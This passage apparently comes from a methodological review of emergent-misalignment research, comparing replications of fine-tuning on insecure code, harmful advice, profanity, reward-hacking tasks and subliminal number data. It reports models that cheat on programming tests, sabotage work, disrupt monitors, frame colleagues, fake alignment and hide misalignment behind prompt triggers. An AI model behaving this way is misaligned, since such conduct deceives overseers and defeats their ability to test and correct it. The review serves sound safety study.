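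The scatological data came from Bostock (2025), who tested in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* whether training on harmless but unpleasant answers could misalign a GPT model. It did, but crude subject matter may also suggest a character, and so may bad language. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes training on helpful answers that a model had rewritten with swear words, keeping the facts and advice. Two models checked the rewritten answers for any other kind of misalignment, and the training data included only those that passed both checks.

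*Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* repeated the exercise with material based on non-duality, the spiritual idea that the self and the world are not separate, and found no emergent misalignment. This single null result suggests that strange data alone is not enough to cause it. The result fits the idea that a dataset must also imply something disreputable about its author, though the material may simply have changed the model less.

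If fine-tuning had only weakened a model's safety training, the model should also have become more willing to fulfil openly harmful requests. Fraser and colleagues found this after harmless fine-tuning. Rao and colleagues tested their misaligned models on a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong signal of greater compliance, even though the models gave harmful answers to harmless questions. Weakened safety training alone does not easily explain this combination.

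To control for disturbance, researchers should use several harmless datasets that are as unfamiliar to the model as the harmful one but carry no obvious social meaning. They can measure unfamiliarity by the loss at the start of training, which is higher when the model predicts the training answers poorly. If the datasets aren't matched this way, the harmful one may change the weights more than the harmless ones because the model has more to learn from it.

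One reader of Woodruff's note suggested testing what a model has learned from unpopular tastes by asking it about opinions that are unpopular but sensible, such as the view that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. A model that had learned to be unpopular should defend that view, while one that had learned to be harmful should recommend following your passion.

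## Attempts to repeat emergent misalignment

Before Betley's experiment appeared, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, retested prompting tricks that other researchers had credited with improving a model's reasoning, such as having it reread the question or answer as an expert. Across six models, they found almost no statistically significant differences. These tricks don't change the model's weights, so the result has no direct bearing on fine-tuning, but the failure to replicate resembles what happened in priming research.

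Emergent misalignment has replicated better than priming, though how much better depends on what counts as a replication. A direct replication trains a model on Betley's insecure code again, while a conceptual replication uses different bad data, such as dangerous medical advice. Priming's defenders relied on conceptual successes while the direct replications failed, so the two kinds of evidence are worth separating here too.

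### Insecure code in GPT-4o

The closest repeats used the original data and model. Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions 7.5% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after fine-tuning on secure code. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, a project from a training programme for AI safety engineers, Tennant, Timm and colleagues got about 6% on the same questions from a single training run.

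Both teams found the effect, but at roughly a third of the 20% rate that Betley's team had reported. All three teams used the same eight questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap. Chance variation in the answers can't explain it either, because Tennant's team collected 240 answers, enough to place their model's rate between about 3% and 9%.

The choice of judge may explain part of the difference. Tennant's team used o4-mini as the judge, while Betley's used GPT-4o, and changing the judge more than doubled one rate in Gupta's rescoring. Variation between runs may explain more, since Betley's team trained ten models and Tennant's trained only one. OpenAI also fine-tunes GPT-4o on its own servers, so outsiders cannot check that the procedure stayed the same.

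Because the control rate is close to zero, even an effect a third of the original size is a clear difference, though such a reduction would look worrying in a priming study. The effect also varied by question. In Schreiber and Goldstein's repeat, average alignment scores fell by about 30 points out of 100 on the questions about having one wish and ruling the world, but by only 2 to 4 points on those about boredom, a dinner party and a tiresome husband.

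A successful repeat doesn't settle what the model has learned. The Alignment Forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that GPT-4o was losing the inhibitions OpenAI had trained into it and reverting towards a plain predictor of text, rather than becoming evil. This is close to the weakened-safety-training explanation that Rao's results counted against, and GPT-4o's refusals count against it too. Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code model refused 98.1% of openly harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for both the secure-code model and the original GPT-4o.

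### Insecure code in open models

The effect is much weaker in models whose weights anyone can download. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) measured a rate of about 6% in Qwen-Coder-32B, the open model that Betley's team had found most affected, and a third of its answers were incoherent. The same data did not misalign the ordinary Qwen-32B chat model, which is not specialised for code. Nadaf measured rates between 1.8% and 5.2% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

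Tennant and colleagues describe the effect in Llama-3.1-8B as very minor, even though they gave their open models a system prompt beginning "You are an uncensored AI", which one might expect to draw out bad answers.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest direct test, on 12 open models. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B became more misaligned with both seeds. With one seed, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was significantly better aligned after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code. Chance could explain this result, since they made 23 such comparisons and about one would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Some of the isolated positive results may also be due to chance, but the results for the two large models remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

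*Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a post on a personal blog, reports a failed attempt to repeat emergent misalignment in Qwen-Coder. This is weaker evidence because one person did the work and used low-precision training, which departed from the original method.

Fine-tuning on insecure code therefore does misalign GPT-4o, although the 20% figure looks high. In smaller open models the effect ranges from slight to undetectable, far less than a reader would expect from that figure.

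### Bad advice in place of bad code

Turner's team wanted models that were easier to study, so they replaced the insecure code with three datasets of conversations. Each dataset paired harmless requests with one kind of harmful answer: bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. In Qwen-32B, which training on insecure code had not affected, misalignment reached 18% to 39%, and more than 99% of the answers were coherent.

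They then fine-tuned nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and every dataset made every model misaligned to some degree. Even a one-billion-parameter Llama gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time. The Gemma models were the hardest to misalign.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on harmful medical, legal or security advice. As controls, they trained the same models on good advice about the same subjects. In all 12 combinations of model and subject, harmful advice produced misalignment rates between 16.7% and 35.0%, while no control exceeded 0.42%. They trained each combination only once, but variation between runs would have to be enormous to produce such a large gap in all 12.

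| Model | Training data | Misalignment rate | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% | Betley and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 7.5% | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 6% | Tennant and colleagues |
| Qwen-Coder-32B | Insecure code | About 6% | Turner and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Insecure code | 1.8–5.2% | Nadaf |
| Qwen-32B | Bad advice, three kinds | 18–39% | Turner and colleagues |
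| Four models, 7B to 27B | Harmful advice, three kinds | 17–35% | Vetter and colleagues |

These rates all come from Betley's eight questions, though the judges differ. Different judges can't easily explain such a large gap between code and advice, and the gap also appears within single projects. Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models all became misaligned after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice. Tennant's team found a much stronger effect in Llama-3.1-8B from medical advice than from code.

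Their medical data were cruder than Turner's. One answer to a question about an irregular heartbeat recommended daily alcohol for depression. The fine-tuned model attributed *Romeo and Juliet* to Mickey Mouse, so it may have learned to give nonsensical answers as well as harmful ones.

Other conceptual repeats changed the training method or the model. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found emergent misalignment in models with no safety training, and also after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs instead of showing it examples. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans (2025) reported that the insecure-code effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1. Evans belongs to Betley's original team, and in priming research an original author's success did not reliably predict what others would find. Most of the repeats that trained models on bad advice come from other groups,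 which makes them more persuasive.

### Whether the advice results are broad

In an online discussion of Turner's study, the critic who compared insecure code with ordinary jailbreaking also objected that Turner's team had obtained stronger misalignment by making the training data more like the test. The team trained its models on harmful English answers to people seeking advice, and most of the test questions were open-ended requests for an opinion or advice. The critic thought the combined evidence showed that misalignment spreads weakly from code to conversation and strongly only between topics within advice-giving, and that neither finding should be called "broad".

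Turner's team replied that they define a domain by its subject, so a model trained to recommend the wrong vitamin has generalized far beyond its training domain if it then suggests starting a pyramid scheme or murdering a husband, even if all of these answers are advice. They also pointed to OpenAI's finding that training a model to cheat on its tasks made it more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight. The critic still thought "bad advice" was a much narrower category than whatever connects insecure code with murder.

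This dispute is partly about terminology, but some of it can be tested. Turner's team had additional judges score how far each answer dealt with medicine, finance, sport or code. For models trained on dangerous sports, 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport. This answers the concern that the models merely repeated their training topic, though a later analysis by someone else found more financial content in the smaller finance-trained models. It doesn't answer the concern about advice, because the models were still tested in conversation.

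Schreiber and Goldstein instead had models complete unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Medical training made all 12 models' completions more misaligned, even though the prompts weren't requests for advice. Some of the prompts concern human safety, which is close to the medical data. On TruthfulQA, which is further from that data, only seven of the 12 models got worse. The behaviour spreads beyond advice, but it weakens with distance from the training data.

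That fits the critic's theory, in which a model generalises misalignment like any other concept, in proportion to how closely its training text connects one situation with another. The critic remarked that Turner's team had also produced "emergent sportiness", which nobody considered alarming. The critic also predicted from this theory that training a model on harmful answers to innocent questions would not teach it to fulfil openly harmful requests, since the training data contain no examples of that. The refusal rates of the misaligned GPT-4o agree with this prediction, whereas a thoroughly malicious character would presumably have fulfilled such requests.

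### The teaching version in a smaller model

Betley's argument that implied intent drives the effect depends on one comparison, between insecure code and the teaching version of the same code.

When Nadaf repeated the comparison in Qwen2.5-14B, the judged rates of misalignment were not in the expected order. Of 400 answers from each model, roughly 7 to 21 were judged misaligned after training on insecure code, and 18 to 32 after training on the teaching version. The ranges overlap, and the numbers are too small to show that the teaching version is worse. Still, a stated legitimate purpose failed to protect this model, which had given no misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

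Nadaf did find a small effect of intent in the first training step. Insecure code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than the teaching version in 69% of his 75 clusters of test prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift the two datasets shared.

Ordinary harmless conversation shifted the model in the same direction as insecure code, and slightly further. So did a version of the code data in which Nadaf had removed the link between request and answer. A large shift on this measure therefore doesn't indicate bad intent. Only the comparison between identical pieces of code isolates intent, and the effect in that comparison is small.

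A supporter of the intent explanation can reasonably object that Nadaf's result doesn't refute it, because insecure code hardly misaligns a 14-billion-parameter model in the first place. If so, the evidence for the explanation comes mainly from OpenAI's larger models, where the results are mixed.

Dubiński and colleagues found 7.1% misalignment in GPT-4.1, but only when the question came with a classroom purpose and an assurance that it was legitimate. If a legitimate purpose had led the model to treat the training data as innocent, a prompt stating such a purpose should have been among the safest. GPT-4.1 seems to have learned to behave badly in that setting, whatever reason the user gave.

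Intent may still influence how far the bad behaviour spreads. In GPT-4o, the teaching version produced almost no misalignment even with the classroom wording. Betley's contrast therefore holds for the original model, but it has not held as a general rule about how language models interpret their training data.

### Human-written text

Other language models wrote nearly all the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues asked whether text written by people could also cause it. They first identified internal features that made a model misaligned when amplified, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. They found fictional villains, accounts of coercion and domination, and sarcastic political commentary.

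The experiment used two training sets, both built from the best 1,000 documents for each of three features. For the first, GPT-4o mini tidied each document but kept its content and tone, and another model wrote a user request that the document could answer. For the second, GPT-4o mini wrote a new request and answer, using the document only as inspiration. Training on the tidied human text never produced a misalignment rate above 4.6%, and the runs with the highest rates also produced many incoherent answers. Training on the synthetic pairs produced rates of up to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent.

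Vetter's team calculated the share of misaligned answers among all answers, including incoherent ones. The usual rate, which counts only coherent answers, can be calculated from their figures. The table gives both rates for the runs at their highest learning rate.

| Model | Training text | Incoherent | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Human | 73.3% | 2.3% | 8.6% |
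| Gemma 2 9B | Synthetic | 16.3% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Human | 32.1% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Synthetic | 9.6% | 10.4% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Human | 82.9% | 1.3% | 7.3% |

Among coherent answers, the advantage of synthetic text shrinks in Gemma 3 and disappears in Gemma 2. A badly damaged model gives few coherent answers, and those are unusual, so these percentages are unreliable. But they make it hard to conclude that human text is harmless. Much of it damaged the model's ability to answer questions so badly that no one could tell what character the model had acquired.

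The human text probably did not convey a villainous persona either, because documents chosen at random had much the same effect. Subject matter did make a difference among the synthetic pairs, where pairs inspired by the selected documents produced 10.4% misalignment in Gemma 3, against 4.0% for pairs inspired by random ones. Vetter's team estimate that the selected documents roughly doubled the odds of a misaligned answer (interval 1.5 to 3.5 times). Their test accounts for differences between models and learning rates but apparently not for the repeated use of eight questions, so a correct interval would probably be wider.

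The synthetic answers differ from the web documents both because a machine wrote them and because they are answers to questions. Training a model on bad advice that people wrote in reply to real questions would separate the effects of these two differences. For now, the evidence for emergent misalignment from ordinary fine-tuning comes almost entirely from machine-written data, much as the evidence for priming came largely from students unscrambling sentences.

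In October 2026, researchers reported reproducing emergent misalignment in Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931 and described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). If the result holds, the effect does not require a model to have read modern writing about dangerous AI, such as stories about rogue chatbots, provided that the later training that taught Talkie to converse did not introduce any. Talkie could instead have imitated human villains, who were common in literature before 1931.

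### Clean results that are false

A failed replication can also mislead. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. A team that trained on this mixture and used only the standard test would have reported a failure to replicate. For GPT-4.1, the system prompt raised the rate from at most 2.1% to 43.3%.

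They found the same pattern with a proposed remedy called inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that accounts for the model's bad behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" attached to every example. The model behaved well without that instruction, but it gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, including one to be "maximally truth-seeking". Those harmless instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

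Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a model needs any harmless data to learn this separation. He trained three open models only on harmful advice, and every request ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The models still behaved much better when the instruction was missing.

| Harmful advice about | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with it |
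|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0–1.0% | 12.2–22.8% |
| Dangerous sports | 1.3–2.5% | 8.8–26.3% |
| Finance | 6.3–16.3% | 21.3–40.0% |

Testing only the plain questions would have revealed almost nothing wrong with the medical models. The separation was less complete for finance, perhaps because money comes up in many ordinary questions. Rewording the instruction lowered the rate in one model from 21.8% to between 10% and 11%, so the model was responding to more than the exact wording.

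Some of the hidden effects are very small. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, GPT-4o in Dubiński's study gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, which was more often than without it. But even the good judge in Liu's study wrongly flagged about 1% of acceptable answers. The 25% result is far stronger evidence that a model with a clean score can still be misaligned.

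### When a moderator is a rescue

If a misaligned persona can stay hidden until someone finds the right trigger, defenders of the claim can dismiss any failed replication by saying the trigger was missing. Bargh's supporters could similarly blame failed priming replications on Belgian students, crowded lecture halls or bored participants.

Some moderators, or conditions that change the size of an effect, are real. A moderator is credible when researchers state it precisely enough to be proved wrong, vary that condition while holding the others fixed, and find that the effect changes as predicted. If it is first proposed to explain a failed replication and nobody tests it separately, it is only a way to rescue the original claim.

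Turner's team tested whether emergent misalignment was a by-product of the training method. Nearly every early study had used LoRA, which restricts the changes to a small set of added weights, and the team suspected that this restriction might force a model to learn something general. They adjusted all the weights of two models instead, an experiment that could have confirmed the suspicion. Qwen-14B still reached 36% misalignment after one pass through the data.

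The personal blog that reported the failure in Qwen-Coder also contains a clear example of a rescue. *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2* attributes that failure to quantisation, the storage of weights at low precision. The next attempt avoided quantisation but also changed the model, its size and the dataset, so it could not test this explanation. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on bad medical advice gave no misaligned answers, and the author then blamed Gemma's resistance and small size.

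The blog is weak evidence even for the second failure. The author collected only 40 answers, and a model with a true misalignment rate of 7% would give no misaligned answers in 40 about one time in 18. Vetter and colleagues' results also count against both explanations as general rules. They quantised every model they trained, and all four became clearly misaligned. Two were Gemma models, and the larger had the highest misalignment rate of the four for medical and legal advice. Quantisation might still interfere with the effect of insecure code, and Gemma models might still be resistant to some datasets, but each explanation needs its own test before it can be used to explain a failed repeat.

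The evidence that model size matters is stronger. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between parameter count and the effect of training on insecure code across 13 models, and a correlation of 0.90 across 12 models trained on medical advice. The second experiment is a check on the first, because the pattern could have disappeared with new data. But both experiments used mostly the same models, and the largest came from only a few families, so size is hard to separate from other differences between developers' models. Schreiber and Goldstein also used an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

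Their suggestion that fine-tuning on insecure code consistently causes emergent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters is less well supported. Among models of up to 32 billion parameters, another team found a non-significant tendency for larger ones to be *less* misaligned. Qwen-Coder-32B shows some effect, while the ordinary Qwen of the same size shows none. A convincing test would use several sizes from one family, the same data and enough training runs at each size to measure how much the results vary.

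Schreiber and Goldstein's other moderator is the amount of training, and their test of it comes closer to an experiment. They saved each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and looked for the last version that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. By that point, models had learned on average 93% of the insecure coding they would eventually learn. "Not significantly more misaligned" is a weak definition of safe, since the comparison could miss a small effect.

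They also trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task, while the alignment gap shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 on their ten-point scale. Teams that fail to repeat the effect can therefore check whether misalignment appears with longer training.

The cues that Dubiński and Saxena studied also pass the test. Each cue came from the training data, and the same trained model answered with and without it. Dubiński's team also gave their classroom wording to models trained on secure code, which showed almost no misalignment, so the wording alone did not cause it. A cue found by trying dozens of prompts on a model that had shown no misalignment in any earlier test would be much weaker evidence, unless it worked again on a newly trained model.

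## Traits induced by reward hacking, harmless facts and unrelated data

The critic of Turner's study objected that training on bad advice had only led to more bad advice. This objection is weaker against persona claims based on other kinds of training. Researchers have trained models to cheat on programming tests, repeat innocent facts, continue lists of numbers, swear, or behave well, and they report changes far outside each task.

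### Cheating on programming tests

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted. For example, if the scoring software counts a clean exit as a pass, a model can write a program that exits before any test runs.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on invented conversations in which the assistant exploits a scoring rule. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. The models then hacked unfamiliar tasks, and some also became misaligned in other ways, as Yudelson and Ivanov recount in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

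MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model in the company's own programming environments. They told the model about the available hacks beforehand, either in its prompt or by training it on synthetic documents that described them. They reported that once the model learned to use the hacks, it also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to be aligned.

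Outsiders can't repeat this directly, because Anthropic's environments and the weights of its Claude models are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, built an open version at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four open models on programming problems with three working hacks. Their control was the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled. In the version with documents, they trained each model with two seeds. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

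| Training run | Average of six tests | Betley's questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Most of the effect comes from the colleague test. Without it, the first Olmo 7B run would average 2.4%, and the rate on that test differed by 26 percentage points between two runs that were identical except for the seed. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its control. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, because its control also drifted towards misalignment.

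Training on the documents about cheating made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning began, an effect MacDiarmid's team had not seen in their model. The documents may therefore have caused some of the misalignment that appears to result from cheating itself.

Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and the hints. Their models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, had to discover the hacks by trial and error in a much more varied set of programming tasks. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. After training, they also cheated more often in some unfamiliar settings. Yet they behaved much as they had before on Betley's questions and MacDiarmid's six tests. Both models could become misaligned, since ordinary fine-tuning in Betley's manner made them so.

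Yudelson and Ivanov offer several explanations. Documents about hacking may teach a model to treat hacking as a single trait of a malicious character, while a wide variety of hacks may teach it only a set of tricks. They call the point about variety "somewhat post-hoc", and say their training may have been too weak or their seeds too few. Testing the role of the documents would require training the same model on the same tasks with and without them.

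An OpenAI experiment gives another reason for caution. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheat on tests, and the model scored 0% on their main misalignment test. They then guessed that the change might be subtler and ran three tests of deception. Adding outcome measures after the first shows no effect is one of the flexible research practices that Simmons and colleagues simulated, although Wang's team openly reported the 0% score.

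Even the tendency to hack generalizes differently across models. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models fine-tuned on some exploits used other exploits more often without being asked, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to hack. Training a model to cheat produces more cheating fairly reliably, but whether it produces a malicious character depends on conditions that nobody has yet isolated.

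### Harmless facts that evoke a person or a period

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues published *Weird Generalization*, which used harmless training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on a few questions and answers about a historical figure, none of which identified the person on its own. The models then took on that figure's persona when answering unrelated questions. In another experiment, models trained on archaic bird names sometimes answered as if it were an earlier century.

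General damage to the model is a poor explanation for such results. Damage might make a model say something rude or false, but there is no particular reason it would make the model claim to be one specific man from history. The trained behaviour doesn't explain the claim either, because the model was never trained to give his name.

The closest thing to an independent replication used no fine-tuning. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that all three open models tested, from Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS, adopted the persona to varying degrees when the biographical facts were put in the prompt. The method also worked for the Terminator and for American presidents. Because the weights never changed, the models must already have been able to get from the facts to the person. But the method failed with the bird names and with two more of the original datasets, on German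 cities and Israeli dishes. Those effects may need fine-tuning, or they may be weaker than the biographical one, and the experiment doesn't show which.

The size of the fine-tuned effect is also very uncertain. The ten Hitler runs by Dubiński's team ranged from zero to 90%, so an average of two or three runs could fall almost anywhere between those values.

### Number lists that carry a preference

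Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that don't mention the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published a version in *Nature* in 2026.

The experiment started with a teacher, a model given a trait in its system prompt, such as a love of owls. The teacher continued lists of random numbers, and a filter removed any output that contained anything else. A student with the same starting weights, but without the prompt, was then fine-tuned on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than a control student did. The control was fine-tuned on numbers from the same teacher model without the owl prompt, so the two sets of training data had the same format, subject and length.

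OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the GPT-4.1 models used in the main experiments, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. But Cloud's team had published working code, unlike the priming teams whose materials had vanished. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) ran that code with few changes on Qwen2.5-7B and confirmed the general result. They trained each student model with five seeds on 10,000 examples.

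One of their largest effects came when they extended the method to politicians. The Qwen control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control's, so the signal was not obvious.

But the prediction did not hold in every case. Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers *less* often after training on numbers generated by teachers that preferred those animals. The effect was smaller in Gemma, and Ministral, a third model, showed almost none. The team had also expected one-digit numbers to carry less of the trait than three-digit numbers, but they carried more.

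Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced some of this unevenness to the training settings. LoRA's rank limits how many independent directions of change its added weights can express. Transfer was usually strongest at a middle rank and disappeared when the team trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. Their results for wolves in Qwen, which named a wolf 8.9% of the time before training, show both patterns.

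| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | Same | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | Same | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The figures in the third row probably don't reflect any transfer. Models trained with an empty system prompt named wolves about as often as the models in that row when tested with the ChatGPT prompt, so that prompt seems to raise the rate by itself.

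The effect is still real if it is an artifact of LoRA, and many people fine-tune with LoRA, but it supports a narrower claim. A wolf preference that vanishes under full training and depends on the wording of the system prompt is hardly a general character. Turner's misaligned models, by contrast, stayed misaligned when the team trained all the weights.

Nief's team also found that results varied more between batches of numbers generated by the teacher than between training seeds. Van der Weijden trained all five students of each teacher on one batch, so the error bars leave out the larger source of variation, and a second batch might have changed which animals transferred. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) handles this better by averaging over five ways of fine-tuning the teacher, with three student seeds for each.

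Other teams have found related effects that are similarly uneven. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) replaced the numbers with paraphrased text in GPT-4.1 nano, and two of five traits transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed traits down chains of models, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model with the trait only scored the student's attempts, and the student never saw any of its text. Removing the difference between this model's scores and an ordinary judge's stopped the transfer.

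Most of these experiments measure a single preference, which is much less than a persona. Van der Weijden's data contain a hint of something wider. Qwen's share of valid one-word answers about animals fell from about 99% to about 50% after training on the biased numbers. The drop could reflect damage to the model, but the category for the other answers also includes cases in which the model expressed its preference at greater length. Nief's team quote a student that answered "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", which a strict scorer could count as a failure to follow instructions and another reader could see as a sign of character. Someone would have to read the answers to tell whether they show damage or a broader change in character.

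### Swearing

To test whether style alone can change a character, one researcher fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 2,000 encyclopedia-style answers rewritten to include swear words. The control model was trained on the original polite answers, but it was not perfectly matched because it used the full set, including answers whose rewritten versions had not passed the checks.

The automatic scores were unreliable. The judge gave very low marks to harmless answers that contained swearing, including a cheerful description of a seed vault. The author changed the judge and told it to ignore profanity, but some bias remained. This error depends on the treatment, as in Yin's study, and would have produced a false persona effect in a model that had learned only to swear.

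The author therefore read the 75 worst-scoring answers and judged only 10 of them clearly malicious, compared with none from the control. The rest were mostly rude, selfish or politically radical. Models trained on insecure code sometimes praise Nazis, whereas the model trained on profanity sounded like an abrasive person who swears a lot. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* takes this difference as support for the persona explanation, because each dataset seems to have evoked the sort of character who would write it.

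The author formed this appealing interpretation after reading the answers, and knew which model had written them. The description, "the sort of person who swears a lot", fits almost any coarse reply. Word association might also be enough to explain the answers, since a swear word early in an answer makes a hostile continuation more likely. The author proposes letting the original model continue from the first swear word to see whether it becomes just as unpleasant, which would be a good test.

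### Training for good behaviour

Narrow good data might improve a model's general character if narrow bad data can worsen it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (June 2026). They wrote fifteen desirable traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, into realistic conversations and rewarded a model for showing them. These conversations made up 5% of its reinforcement learning. The baseline model had the same amount of training, using only standard data.

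The treated model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, by 9.1 percentage points on average. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were significant. Another model received trait training only in conversations about health, and improved on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects. It avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the baseline. Its gain of 3.7 points on the evaluation taken from Betley's team was not significant (p = 0.27).

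The best control in the study used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. The model trained this way did no better than the baseline on any of ten evaluations, while training for the trait significantly improved results on seven. So exposure to the conversations doesn't explain the gains.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether the treated model scored higher only because it refused more. Its refusals on the alignment evaluations rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. But when they compared only questions that both models had answered, the treated model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. It also did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, with a smaller average gain of 3.6 points.

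The error bars cover variation between test samples, not between training runs, and the study describes only one model for each condition. The treated model also beat the baseline by 7.1 points on a software engineering test, which trait training would not obviously improve, so its advantage may partly be due to a lucky training run. However, three models trained on different versions of the trait data all improved, while the model trained with the generic reward did not. That pattern is more convincing than the count of 44, but only OpenAI has the data and models to repeat the experiment.

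### What a personality questionnaire measures

Some researchers give a model a personality questionnaire before and after an intervention and treat a changed score as a changed personality. But a model can score as agreeable just by associating itself with words in the questionnaire, such as "considerate", without acting agreeably during some other task, when nothing mentions the trait. Similarly, the words shown to participants in Doyen's replication probably made them think of old age but didn't make them walk more slowly.

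Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, measured both self-reported traits and behavior in 12 models. Telling the models to adopt an agreeable persona strongly raised their self-rated agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95, p < 0.001). To measure sycophancy, they had each model answer a moral dilemma and then repeated the question with a user's opposing opinion. The persona had no detectable effect on how often the models switched to the user's opinion (0.03, p = 0.67). The two coefficients may be on different scales, so their ratio means little.

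Without any assigned persona, self-ratings were also poor predictors of behaviour. About 24% of the links between a trait score and a behaviour were significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% ran in that direction, so self-ratings may predict behaviour better in larger models.

Han's team set the persona with a prompt, but training might change behaviour more deeply. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) looked at instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Instruction tuning raised questionnaire scores for socially desirable traits in 11 of 12 comparisons, but on a separate measure of the same traits, scores rose in seven and fell in five.

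Self-reports and behaviour sometimes change together. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models towards narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, and found significant shifts in both questionnaire scores and moral decisions. A study still has to measure behaviour to find out whether it agrees with the self-report.

### Which of these findings are hardest to explain away

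| Claim | Example of a reported effect | What it predicts | Repeats by other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking leads to malice | 65% on one test, 39% with another seed | Many kinds of bad behaviour | One partial success, one null result |
| Facts evoke a person | 0 to 90%, depending on the run | One particular identity | Biographical facts worked in prompts; bird names did not |
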